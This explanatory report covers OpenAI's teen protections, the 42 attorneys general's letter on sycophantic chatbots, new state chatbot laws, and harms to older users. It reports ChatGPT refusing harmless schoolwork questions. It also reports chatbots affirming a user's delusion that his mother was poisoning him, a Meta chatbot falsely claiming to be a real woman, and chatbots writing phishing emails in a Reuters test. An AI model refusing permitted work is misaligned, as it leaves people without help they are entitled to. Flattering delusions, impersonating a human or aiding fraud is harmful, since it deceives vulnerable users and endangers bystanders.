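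In one of OpenAI's published examples, according to Fox News, a 15-year-old asks ChatGPT for romantic roleplay. Safety comes before giving the user what they asked for, so ChatGPT should refuse and make clear that it is not human. It should also avoid scolding the teenager for an ordinary wish to be loved. It might ask about the people in their life, or offer to help them work out what to say to someone they like.

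The example works only if ChatGPT can identify which user is 15. In December 2025 the protections covered users who had said at sign-up that they were under 18 and those whose accounts were linked to a parent's. OpenAI was just starting to introduce age prediction. A 15-year-old who had claimed to be 25, and whose parents had not linked an account, would probably have got the adult's answer.

OpenAI described the principles as intended behaviour, which is a weaker claim than a report of what its models do. But it also said the principles had guided its earlier work, including the restrictions on linked accounts. The company can use a published standard to help show that it took the problem seriously, and an attorney general can check the product against it.

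### Testing the alerts

The fullest test of the 2025 controls was *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Texas at Austin. The researchers used an AI model to write questions that a child might ask, then revised them repeatedly to see whether ChatGPT would give an unsuitable answer. Trained adults typed the revised questions into the ordinary ChatGPT website through an account set up for a child. They watched the linked parent's inbox to see which conversations produced an alert.

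They covered seven subjects. Privacy violations, fraud, hate speech and malware produced no alerts. Physical harm produced the most, and pornography and some health questions produced them occasionally. In two examples the researchers described in detail, the alerts arrived after four and twelve minutes.

OpenAI had promised alerts about self-harm, so the lack of alerts for four of the subjects, including malware, shows a narrow policy and not necessarily a fault. A parent might still be surprised by how narrow it was. The alerts about pornography are harder to explain, because OpenAI's description of the launch gave parents no reason to expect them. Ersoz and colleagues could see only the alerts that reached the inbox, and they acknowledged that email problems or unpublished rules could explain some of the pattern.

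ChatGPT's answers were better than its alerts. The version then in use rarely gave the child account anything unsuitable, and most lapses involved health or mildly sexual material. The older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. But ChatGPT also refused harmless questions about anatomy homework, history sources that contained slurs, and how to stay safe from hackers. Parents received no notice of these refusals, so they could not tell that the protection was blocking schoolwork.

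The study has weaknesses. An AI model wrote the first version of every question, and no specialist in child development checked whether children talk like that. Some of the imagined children were between 10 and 12, below ChatGPT's minimum age. ChatGPT 5 did most of the judging of ChatGPT's answers, although people checked a sample. This affects the alert results less, since the researchers only had to look in the inbox. A more serious limitation for the states is the lack of a separate category for suicide and self-harm, which were the main reason for the alerts.

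Nelson (2026), in *ChatGPT Safety Notifications*, tested the alerts by repeatedly using explicit language that ChatGPT had said should lead to one. None arrived. Her company sells a competing product for monitoring children, so she had a commercial reason to publish a failure. ChatGPT may also have been wrong about what OpenAI's reviewers look for, and a reviewer might have recognised the test. Still, a parent would reasonably expect repeated explicit statements to be easy to detect.

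Neither test shows how often an alert reaches the parents of a teenager in real danger. No outside researcher could measure that without relying on real crises. OpenAI could compare the cases its software flagged with what its reviewers decided and, where a family or an emergency service later reported back, with what happened next.

### Testing the principles

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026), a larger experiment, tested whether telling a chatbot to follow rules like OpenAI's makes it safer for teenagers. The researchers worked with 12 clinicians to create 106 situations, such as a teenager hinting at suicidal thoughts or asking for a diagnosis. One AI model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, and another scored the replies against 22 safety criteria. The researchers tested 18 chatbot configurations from several companies, first without special instructions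 and then with a prompt that was based on OpenAI's under-18 principles and said the user was between 13 and 17.

The overall failure rate fell from 43.3 to 24.9 per cent, and every chatbot improved. These rates are higher than the share of conversations with failures, because a chatbot failed a criterion if it violated that criterion in any version of a situation.

The instructions worked best where they named something the chatbot should not do. Failure rates fell from 26 to 5 per cent for romantic or sexual boundaries and from 54 to 15 per cent for emotional dependence, although many of the improved replies met the standard only in part. The failure rate stayed at 52 per cent when a teenager showed indirect signs of suicide risk without mentioning suicide, and close to 75 per cent for responses to recent self-harm. A chatbot instructed to refuse romantic roleplay can do so as soon as a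 user requests it, but an instruction to put safety first does not help much if the chatbot fails to detect the danger.

When the teenager turned down help from other people, failures over emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points without the special prompt, but by only 1.6 points with it. Mock and colleagues also read the reasoning that nine of the chatbots, none of them OpenAI's, had saved before replying. When that reasoning identified a risk but favoured skipping or delaying a step that the criteria required, the reason was almost always that the teenager had refused that step. A human counsellor would be expected to return to the subject if a child might be in danger, even though respecting a refusal is usually polite.

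The experiment used versions of the models that developers can access directly, so it did not include the blocking software, human reviewers or parent alerts in the ChatGPT app. It also tested models from 2026. Without the special prompt, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate, at 14 per cent. The scoring model usually agreed with the clinicians, but most of those agreements were about whether a criterion applied at all. Only 58 comparisons concerned how well a chatbot had replied. The large differences between criteria are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

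### What critics wanted, and OpenAI's case for privacy

Critics began objecting before the controls were available. Bloomberg columnist Olson (2025) wrote in September that technology companies tend to add safeguards only after their products have hurt someone, and that OpenAI's new limits should be difficult for children to get around. Consumer Reports later quoted a critic who said that the controls put the burden on parents to set, block or opt out of things, when the company should be building a safer product.

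OpenAI answered that parental controls were both a permanent feature and a stopgap until age prediction was ready. ChatGPT would then apply the teenage settings automatically, including when a user's age was uncertain. Until then, the company said, the controls were the most effective way for parents to get their children into the under-18 experience. This largely concedes that in the autumn of 2025 protection depended on parents. The families most likely to link accounts were those already paying attention, and a teenager whose parents had never heard of ChatGPT got no alerts. Linking also required the teenager to accept, which weakens any argument that parents could reasonably have avoided the harm.

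Teenagers could also use ChatGPT outside the linked account, as Consumer Reports pointed out. OpenAI had already said that its guardrails were "not foolproof" and advised parents to talk to their children about AI. Notifying parents when a teenager unlinks is useful, but it doesn't reveal accounts they never knew about. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which advised OpenAI on the controls, called them a good starting point when they launched. Eleven months later, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky asked for evidence that the company's newer safeguards worked.

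The complaint that alerts may come too late is harder to resolve, because the human review that delays them also prevents most false alarms. OpenAI said it would rather raise an occasional false alarm than stay silent. A fully automatic system would be faster, but parents who had received several false warnings might ignore a real one. OpenAI could shorten the delay by hiring more reviewers or reviewing the most urgent cases first. If it published a target for response times, families could judge whether it had done enough.

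OpenAI's clearest disagreement with people who wanted parents to have more control was over privacy. Sam Altman said in September that the company put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, according to EMARKETER. Yet in an October document on its safety work, OpenAI (2025) wrote that teenagers had privacy rights, which it would respect and balance. The company shares only what a parent or emergency responder needs to protect the teenager.

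There is a good safety argument for not letting parents read every message. Some teenagers are afraid of a parent. Others might stop confiding in ChatGPT and tell nobody if they knew a parent could read everything they wrote. Mock and colleagues noted from earlier research that adolescents often fear that telling a professional about self-harm will lead to a call to their parents.

Parents have reasonable arguments too. Research cited in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) found that they want controls that let them step in promptly and understand what is going on. The American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft of the under-18 principles, said in OpenAI's announcement that young people's use of AI should be "thoroughly supervised and discussed with trusted adults". Supervision and discussion are difficult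 for a parent who learns nothing until there is a crisis.

Ersoz and colleagues suggested a compromise: sending parents short summaries when ChatGPT had shown a warning or blocked a question. Parents would have learned about the refused anatomy homework, and perhaps about a problem that had not yet become an emergency. The summaries would need careful limits, because a single line about sexuality could out a gay teenager to a hostile parent just as a full transcript could.

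## The letter from 42 attorneys general, December 2025

On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about chatbots that flatter their users or reinforce false beliefs. The August letter had relied mainly on documents from Meta and dealt mostly with sexual conversation. The December letter concerned users of every age, named the kinds of state law the companies might be breaking, and listed 16 changes for them to commit to by 16 January 2026.

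The attorneys general of Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the group, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). The recipients were OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Anthropic, xAI and Perplexity AI, along with five from the companion app business: Character Technologies, Replika, Luka, Chai AI and Nomi AI.

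The signatories came from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. New York signed, as did Florida and Oregon, which later sued OpenAI. California did not sign, nor did Tennessee and North Carolina, which had helped lead the August letter. The Associated Press' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had already told OpenAI in September that he had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT and children, so his absence probably doesn't mean he disagreed with the letter. Press reports also put the coalition behind the June 2026 subpoena at 42, but the two groups may have different members.

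### Whom the letter named

The attorneys general wrote that sycophantic and delusional output had harmed "children, the elderly, and those with mental illness", as well as people with no prior vulnerability. The deaths they listed included those of people aged 76 and 83. New Jersey's Matthew Platkin named the same three groups when he announced the letter, according to the Morristown Minute's *Coalition attorneys general urge tech companies curb harmful AI*. Two weeks earlier, 36 attorneys general had told Congress that AI posed particular risks to children and seniors, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. States had therefore publicly raised risks to seniors more than six months before seniors reportedly appeared in the subpoena.

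None of the 16 demands mentions older people, while several are specifically about children. Older users would benefit from better testing and clearer warnings, but the attorneys general did not ask for any measures designed for them, such as an alert to a relative.

The letter also gives little evidence about children that is specific to OpenAI. It lists ten kinds of disturbing conversation, including bots that pursued romances with children and told them to hide the relationship from their parents. Almost all of these examples come from reports on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. The attorneys general said many of their offices had received similar complaints, but did not say how many concerned ChatGPT. Their best evidence about OpenAI was the company's own account of the faulty GPT-4o update, which they cited and partly copied into their definition of sycophancy.

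### How a chatbot's replies could break the law

The letter defines "delusional output" as output that is false or likely to mislead the user, including output that makes the chatbot seem human. This definition is broad enough to cover both a chatbot telling a lonely widower that it loves him and one giving the wrong date for a battle. A court would probably require more than a wrong answer to find that a company had broken the law.

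The attorneys general said their states' laws require companies to warn users of risks, keep defective products off the market, avoid unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices, and protect children's privacy online. They were "concerned" that the companies were violating these laws, which is weaker than alleging it in court. The Raines also base their product liability claims on the duties to warn and to avoid defects.

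The attorneys general had compared chatbots to human adults in August, but in December they concentrated on developers' decisions about how much influence users' approval has in training, what to test before release, and what to do when they learn of harm. They argued that a company could be liable if it failed during training and testing to prevent illegal or harmful output, or failed to correct it after release.

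Suppose ChatGPT agrees with a frightened man that his neighbours are poisoning him. On this theory, a state could try to show that OpenAI knew its training made such replies more likely and released the model without adequate testing. OpenAI's May 2025 admissions would help the state show both points, at least for the April update. The state would not have to show that anybody at OpenAI wanted that reply.

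The attorneys general accepted that developers may not intend their models to be sycophantic. Intent matters little to a claim about unfairness or missing warnings compared with a criminal case. The letter also says that state criminal codes may prohibit some of the conversations, such as those in which a chatbot encourages a crime, presses someone towards suicide or gives mental health advice without a licence.

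One case the letter cites is *Commonwealth v. Carter*, in which the highest court in Massachusetts upheld a young woman's conviction for involuntary manslaughter over what she had said to her boyfriend before his suicide. She knew him and the danger he was in. A prosecutor would struggle to find anyone at OpenAI who knew as much about a particular user at the time. The prosecutor would have to argue that the company as a whole was reckless, and it is uncertain whether a court would accept that.

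The letter also calls sycophantic replies "dark patterns", a term for designs that undermine a user's free choice. A typical example is a cancel button that a company has made hard to find. A reply that urges a teenager to keep chatting could have a similar effect, although nobody wrote it in advance.

Some of the letter's other arguments depend on where the child lives, because they rely on laws that most states could not use. Maryland prohibits companies from encouraging children to act against their own interests, and Vermont's law gives online businesses a duty of care towards children. The attorneys general also said that a chatbot violates parents' rights when it tells a child to keep secrets from them, and cited Supreme Court cases on those rights. But those cases restrict governments, so they are of little use against a private company.

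### The 16 demands

The table groups the main demands and compares them with what OpenAI had done by the end of 2025.

| What the attorneys general wanted | What OpenAI had done | Where that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release, with a public commitment to release the results first | Promised in May to test each release for sycophancy; published scores for its October model | Published those scores more than three weeks after the model went live |
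| Independent audits that regulators can review, and outside researchers free to publish | Worked with more than 170 mental health experts | Experts who advise a company are not auditing it |
| A permanent warning about harmful output on the chat screen | Showed a general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes | The notice does not mention psychological harm |
| Documented recall procedures with a record of success | Withdrew the GPT-4o update within days | One withdrawal is not much of a record |
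| Public incident logs, response times and direct notice to affected users | Explained the GPT-4o fault in two public posts; estimated how many users show signs of distress | A public post is not direct notice; the parental controls launched without a target time for reviewing alerts |
| Safety decisions kept separate from revenue, with named executives responsible | Made safety commitments to California and Delaware in October | Only internal records could show how far revenue affects a release |
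| Replies suited to a user's age, and a published protocol for telling parents or police about danger | Introduced parental controls and alerts in September and under-18 principles on 18 December | Missed teenagers who gave a false age; at launch, was still deciding when to call the police |

A chatbot is easier to recall than a car, because the company can restore an earlier version on its own servers. It is harder to decide when a model is bad enough to withdraw. The attorneys general wanted recalls when a company "cannot stem" dangerous output, but gave no threshold. In April 2025 the users who tried the new GPT-4o seemed to like it, so a company that relied on complaints might have waited much longer to withdraw it.

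The reporting demands have a similar problem. The attorneys general asked companies to publish the specific changes they made to training and testing whenever they detected sycophantic and delusional output. Since "delusional" includes anything false, OpenAI would, on a literal reading, have to publish something after every factual error it found. The suggested 24-hour response for "high-risk outputs" is more practical because it is based on the severity of the danger.

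Separating safety from revenue would probably be the hardest change. A company can put different people in charge of the two, and the attorneys general wanted safety to count in the performance reviews of staff and leaders. But a chatbot that people enjoy using will tend to earn more, and they may enjoy it partly because it flatters them. The attorneys general also asked for protected channels for employees and contractors to raise concerns about sycophancy. These workers would be among the first to see a company choose a more popular model over a safer one.

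The demands were not legally binding, but like the August letter they put the companies on notice, this time of possible remedies as well.

OpenAI told the Epoch Times that it was reviewing the letter and shared the attorneys general's concerns, according to Friedman's *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* (2025). It said it was continuing to train ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations and direct people to real-world support. It did not say which of the 16 changes it would make. The attorneys general had asked for answers by email and for meetings with Pennsylvania and New Jersey, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter*. OpenAI may well have replied by the January deadline, but no reply is public.

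### New York's chatbot laws

New York already had a law on AI companions when James signed the letter. Since 5 November 2025, it has required their operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and direct the user to a crisis service, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. Operators must also remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. James enforces the law, and the fines help pay for suicide prevention, WSHU (2025) reported.

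A stricter bill for minors followed in January 2026. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) described it as "written in partnership with" James, so the official who subpoenaed OpenAI also helped write new rules for its industry. The original text, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), applied to most chatbots and would have stopped them from calling themselves "I" when talking to a minor. Its list of unsafe features also included flattery that took priority over the user's safety. The Business Council, an employers' group, objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an early version would effectively ban minors from useful general-purpose tools.

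Governor Hochul signed the final version on 28 October 2026. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that it prohibits a dozen features when a companion chatbot interacts with someone under 18, including pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm and building emotional dependency. The attorney general can seek damages, the shutdown of the chatbot and the destruction of data. She can also seek a civil penalty of up to $25,000 (Xinhua, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*, 2026), five times the basic maximum under New York's consumer protection statute.

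Most states' AI companion laws protect minors only if the company knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. New York will require companies to check users' ages by several methods, including at least one that does not depend on government identification, and to delete the age data afterwards, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

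The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is unlikely to help the states with anything ChatGPT did in 2024 or 2025. There may also be a dispute about whether it covers ChatGPT. The January bill referred to chatbots, but the title of the final version, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, refers to companions. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is a general assistant, and the state could reply that ChatGPT retains information about its users and that many of them confide in it.

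### California's chatbot laws

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. CalMatters (2025) gave ChatGPT as an example of a chatbot the law covers. The law requires companies to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. For users they know are minors, companies must also provide break reminders and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material.

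Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, AB 1064, in the same season. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexually explicit interactions, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025). Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that Newsom worried the bill could become a total ban for minors. His worry was reasonable, since hardly any developer can promise that its chatbot will never produce such a reply.

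On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which the legislature named "Adam's Law". It requires companies to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and to take reasonable steps to reduce those risks (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The main duties begin on 1 July 2027.

Several of SB 1119's requirements go further than the parental controls OpenAI launched in 2025, which let a parent turn memory off. Under SB 1119, memory and push notifications must be off by default for children, and a child may chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, and they apply even if no parent has linked an account. A teenager in California therefore could not escape the restrictions by unlinking a parent's account, as was possible with OpenAI's controls, an obvious weakness.

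If a company decides that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. It must not notify the parent if that would put the child at risk of serious harm. OpenAI already sends alerts, so it may not need to change much. Companies must also take reasonable measures against excessive flattery, simulated romance, claims of a special relationship, and replies that discourage a child from confiding in an adult.

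Larger companies need an independent audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years after. The attorney general receives a summary and can demand the full report "for cause", but must keep it confidential. The December letter had asked for more openness than this.

The law also specifies how to count violations, which consumer protection law leaves open. A company can owe up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can sue as well.

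However, SB 1119 seems to create its own gap. It deletes the parts of SB 243 that protect known minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, but its replacements start six months later. The suicide protocol requirement continues throughout.

Neither New York nor California prohibits minors from using chatbots, and Levy described those states as being at the forefront of legislation in this area. A press claim that more than 100 state laws ban young people from using chatbots is therefore hard to believe. The figure may come from counting a much wider range of AI laws or bills.

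### The federal attempt to override state laws

Two days after the letter, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order told the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs* noted an exception for child safety laws. That exception appears in the order's instructions for drafting a federal law, so it may not stop the task force from suing over a state's child safety law.

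An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. Overriding state law, known as preemption, normally requires a federal statute or a regulation that Congress has authorised. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, made this argument against the order. So did Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who said before Trump signed it that only Congress could preempt the states.

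The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026. A House draft in June would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. OpenAI might try to use such a statement in New York, where complying with the commission's rules is a complete defence under the consumer protection statute. But a policy statement gives an agency's view of the law and is not a rule.

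None of these efforts had produced a statute by 29 November 2026, so the states' consumer protection laws and the new chatbot laws still stood. The leading bill, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, all of which the attorneys general had asked for in December 2025. Lori Trahan, its Democratic sponsor, now wants the federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed, and Democrats will control the House from January.

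Even without that change, the bill would leave in place general consumer protection law, which the December letter relied on heavily. The bill also explicitly exempts state laws that protect minors. Broadband Breakfast's account of the bill mentions no such exemption for older people, who would have to rely mainly on the general law.

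## What was known about harm to older users by mid-2026

The December letter listed the deaths of a 76-year-old man and an 83-year-old woman. The man had been talking to a chatbot made by Meta. The woman had never used ChatGPT, according to her estate, but her son killed her after months of conversations with it. Neither death was a case of ChatGPT harming an older user. There is also evidence about criminals using chatbots to write scam emails to older people.

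A chatbot company can read what a confused user types and change how its model replies, but it may know little about the relative a user has come to fear and nothing about the stranger a user plans to cheat.

### A retired chef and a Meta chatbot

Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef from Piscataway, New Jersey, had a stroke in 2017. He recovered physically, but his family said he never regained the concentration he needed to cook. Horwitz (2025) reported in the Reuters investigation *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* that Facebook was his main social outlet apart from his wife and children. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

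On Facebook Messenger he began talking to "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character that Meta had created. His first message was the letter T, apparently a typing error. The chatbot flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was a real woman and invited him to an apartment in New York, giving an address. He had told it about his stroke and that he was confused.

He set off to meet her on the evening of 25 March 2025. His family had tried to talk him out of it, hidden his phone and called the police, who told Linda they could not stop him from leaving. He fell while hurrying to the train in the dark and died three days later.

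Meta declined to comment on the death. He was out that night only because a chatbot had invited him, though a man in his condition might have fallen on any evening walk. His daughter, Julie, thought he would probably not have believed a woman was waiting for him if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. She may well be right, since he had asked several times whether "Billie" was real, which suggests he had doubts that an honest answer could have confirmed.

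The whole exchange was only about a thousand words long, so OpenAI's best-known weakness, the decline of its safeguards in long conversations, would not explain a case like this one. Reminders to take a break would not have prevented it either. The chat opened with a notice that the messages were AI-generated, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The blue tick that Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic stayed beside the character's picture.

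Meta's internal rules did not restrict its chatbots from claiming to be real people or suggesting a meeting. After Reuters asked about the rules, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic roleplay with children but kept those that allowed it with adults. Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter found that "Billie" was still proposing dates. Meta's response to public anger about children therefore did nothing to protect confused older adults like Wongbandue, who was 76.

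The case is much weaker evidence about OpenAI. Meta had given its chatbot a woman's name and picture and placed it among messages from his friends, while ChatGPT is an assistant that people open deliberately. The attorneys general could reasonably use his death to show what an older user may be vulnerable to, but not how ChatGPT would have replied.

### A mother in Connecticut

Suzanne Adams, 83, lived in Greenwich, Connecticut, with her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker. In early August 2025 he killed her and then himself. He had posted several hours of YouTube videos that showed him scrolling through his conversations with ChatGPT.

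Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, reported that in those conversations the chatbot told him he was not mentally ill, agreed that people were conspiring against him and said he had been chosen for a divine purpose. It also affirmed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and that she and a friend had tried to poison him.

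First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft in San Francisco on 11 December 2025. It was the first wrongful death suit to connect a chatbot to a homicide. The estate argues that ChatGPT was a defective product that made Soelberg emotionally dependent on it while describing the people around him as enemies. It alleges that OpenAI instructed GPT-4o not to challenge false premises. Like the Raines, the estate claims that OpenAI cut safety testing short. It says the company did so to launch a day before Google, and that Microsoft approved the release knowing that testing had been cut short.

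If OpenAI did give that instruction, it may have had an innocent purpose, such as keeping the model from correcting a novelist who asks for help with a plot about poisoned air vents. But a man who believes that his mother is poisoning him badly needs correction, and the model would have to distinguish between the two.

In its first statement on the suit, OpenAI called the deaths "incredibly heartbreaking" and promised to review the filings, but did not address the merits. It listed improvements it had made, including wider access to crisis hotlines, safer models for sensitive conversations, and parental controls, which could not have helped a 56-year-old man or his mother.

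The published chats support the claim that ChatGPT endorsed Soelberg's delusions about Adams, but they contain no specific conversation about killing her. Soelberg's estate has sued separately, claiming that the chatbot encouraged him to kill her, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Adams's estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full chat history, which could confirm or undermine that claim.

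OpenAI is likely to point out that the user was already ill, as it did about Adam Raine. The estate accepts that Soelberg was mentally unstable before he encountered GPT-4o, but argues that this called for more care, because a chatbot designed to agree with its users is most dangerous to someone who is losing touch with reality. This is a good argument, but the estate still has to show that he would not have killed his mother if the chatbot had challenged him or said nothing.

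Adams's death is poor evidence that older people face a special risk from ChatGPT, because a younger wife or flatmate could have been in the same danger. It may be more useful to the states as support for an unfairness claim, because Adams could not reasonably have avoided the harm. She had no account or settings to change, did not know what the chatbot was telling her son, and would not have seen any warning on his screen. A state would first have to persuade a court that the law protects bystanders as well as customers.

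### Two estates in two courts

The bank's suit is one of the twelve that the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated and put on hold in February 2026. Judge Ethan Schulman, who had taken over the cases by the summer, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs on 4 August, with four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). This is an early step and does not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to Adams's death.

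Soelberg's estate sued in federal court on 29 December 2025. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explained that the state suit is about his mother's killing and the federal one about his suicide. Because the legal claims are the same, OpenAI asked the court in March 2026 to dismiss or pause the federal case. A federal court can do so in exceptional circumstances if a parallel state case will resolve the dispute.

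Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April. He had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle the federal one. ChatGPT might have contributed to one of the deaths but not the other. The claim that OpenAI failed to warn depends on what the company knew or should have known, and it may have known more about the risk of self-harm than about the risk to other people.

The judge's distinction could matter to the states. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of distress among its users did not measure danger to anyone else. Internal documents could show whether OpenAI had studied that danger before August 2025 or hardly considered it.

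### Scam emails written by chatbots

Americans aged 60 and over lost at least $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, according to FBI figures in a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management (2025) republished. That total includes fraud committed without AI. Complaints from this age group about phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people into revealing sensitive information, rose more than eightfold that year.

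Reuters tested whether chatbots would write phishing emails aimed at older people and whether the emails would work. Its reporters used ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI, Claude and DeepSeek to produce several dozen emails, then picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard University, sent several of the nine to each of 108 volunteers, whom he and Reuters had recruited through a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California.

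The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study of behaviour around emails, and a Harvard ethics committee had approved it. Anyone who clicked a link reached a page explaining that it was part of the study. Nobody lost money or gave away bank details.

About 11 per cent of the volunteers clicked, or roughly 12 people. Because the sample was small, the true rate for similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 18 per cent. The researchers had also chosen the most persuasive emails, as a criminal might, so the result doesn't show how well an average one would work. Members of a computer club may be more used to email than most people their age, which could have lowered the figure.

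Reuters compared the result with 5.8 per cent, the share of simulated scam emails that fooled employees in tests run by clients of the security firm Proofpoint. Proofpoint's figure is a share of millions of emails, while Heiding's is a share of people who each received several, so the comparison does not show that older people are twice as gullible. Heiding's test also had no younger group and no emails written by humans, so it cannot show that age or AI made the difference. In an earlier study of university students, he had found that emails generated by ChatGPT could be as effective as ones that people wrote.

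Recipients clicked on five of the nine emails, two written by Meta AI, two by Grok and one by Claude. Nobody clicked on an email written by ChatGPT or DeepSeek. This is only weak evidence that ChatGPT's emails are less persuasive, because the test was not designed to compare the chatbots. At most three of the nine emails came from ChatGPT, and their subjects may have been less tempting.

Clicking on a scam email is not itself a financial loss, but it can lead to one. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired doctor, clicked on a Meta AI email about a discount programme for seniors. He did not need a discount and could not explain why he had clicked. The previous Christmas, he had given his credit card details to a real scammer, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

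Reuters also heard from three men who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia. They said they routinely used ChatGPT there to translate, role-play and write believable replies to victims. One of them, Duncan Okindo, called it the AI tool that scammers used most. Three accounts cannot establish how common the practice is, and the uses they describe go well beyond phishing emails. But the men had seen the work firsthand and had no obvious reason to single out ChatGPT.

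OpenAI had acknowledged this risk by March 2023, when its technical report on GPT-4 stated that the model was useful for drafting phishing emails. The report also stated that the company had trained its models to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests. More than two years later, Reuters found in tests that ChatGPT's refusals were inconsistent, including after the release of GPT-5. OpenAI declined to comment on the results, but said that it relied on several layers of safety and that its investigators looked for abuse and cut off the people responsible.

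That second line of defence is probably the more promising. The same email inviting pensioners to support a charity can be honest fundraising or fraud, depending on whether the charity exists. A model that refused every such request would fail honest fundraisers, who vastly outnumber scammers in most places. The company is better placed than the model to notice one account producing hundreds of appeals for charities with different names. Commercial pressure also discourages strict rules. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Reuters that the company with the loosest rules has an advantage in attracting users.

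The states would have difficulty building a case from any of this. A criminal chooses the victim, sends the email and takes the money, so OpenAI could argue that its part was too remote. Laws against AI fraud generally punish the fraudster, not the company whose software was used. Texas, for example, made it a crime to run financial scams with AI-generated material, but the providers of the computer services involved are not liable. A deception claim might be easier if OpenAI had knowingly overstated to the public how reliable its safeguards against fraud were.

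### Advice and company

Older people who use ChatGPT themselves may face more ordinary risks than the ones in these cases, such as bad advice about medicine or money. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists poor tax advice and dangerous medical advice among the harms that the eight states alleged in October 2026. The states have not yet proved either.

The harm from bad advice often grows with age. Someone who takes six medicines is at greater risk from a careless answer about a seventh, and a retired person has less time to earn back lost savings. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users adds to the danger. If a 78-year-old woman writes that her blood pressure tablets make her dizzy and that she would feel better without them, a sycophantic model might support stopping them, when it should tell her to speak to her doctor or pharmacist first.

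The same woman might also benefit. If she cannot see a doctor for weeks, she could learn from a good reply that the dizziness is a reason to call today. Wongbandue's family faced a three-month wait for a dementia screening. A chatbot would have helped him if it had detected his confusion and suggested he show the conversation to his wife.

The argument over companionship is similar. Linda Wongbandue told Horwitz that many people in her age group had depression and that it would be fine if AI could guide someone out of a slump, but she objected to the flirtation. Alison Lee, a former researcher on Meta's responsible AI team, saw nothing inherently wrong with people turning to a chatbot for advice without judgment or to complain about their day. She was concerned about the commercial incentive, because she believed the most effective way to keep people coming back is to exploit their wish to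 be seen and affirmed.

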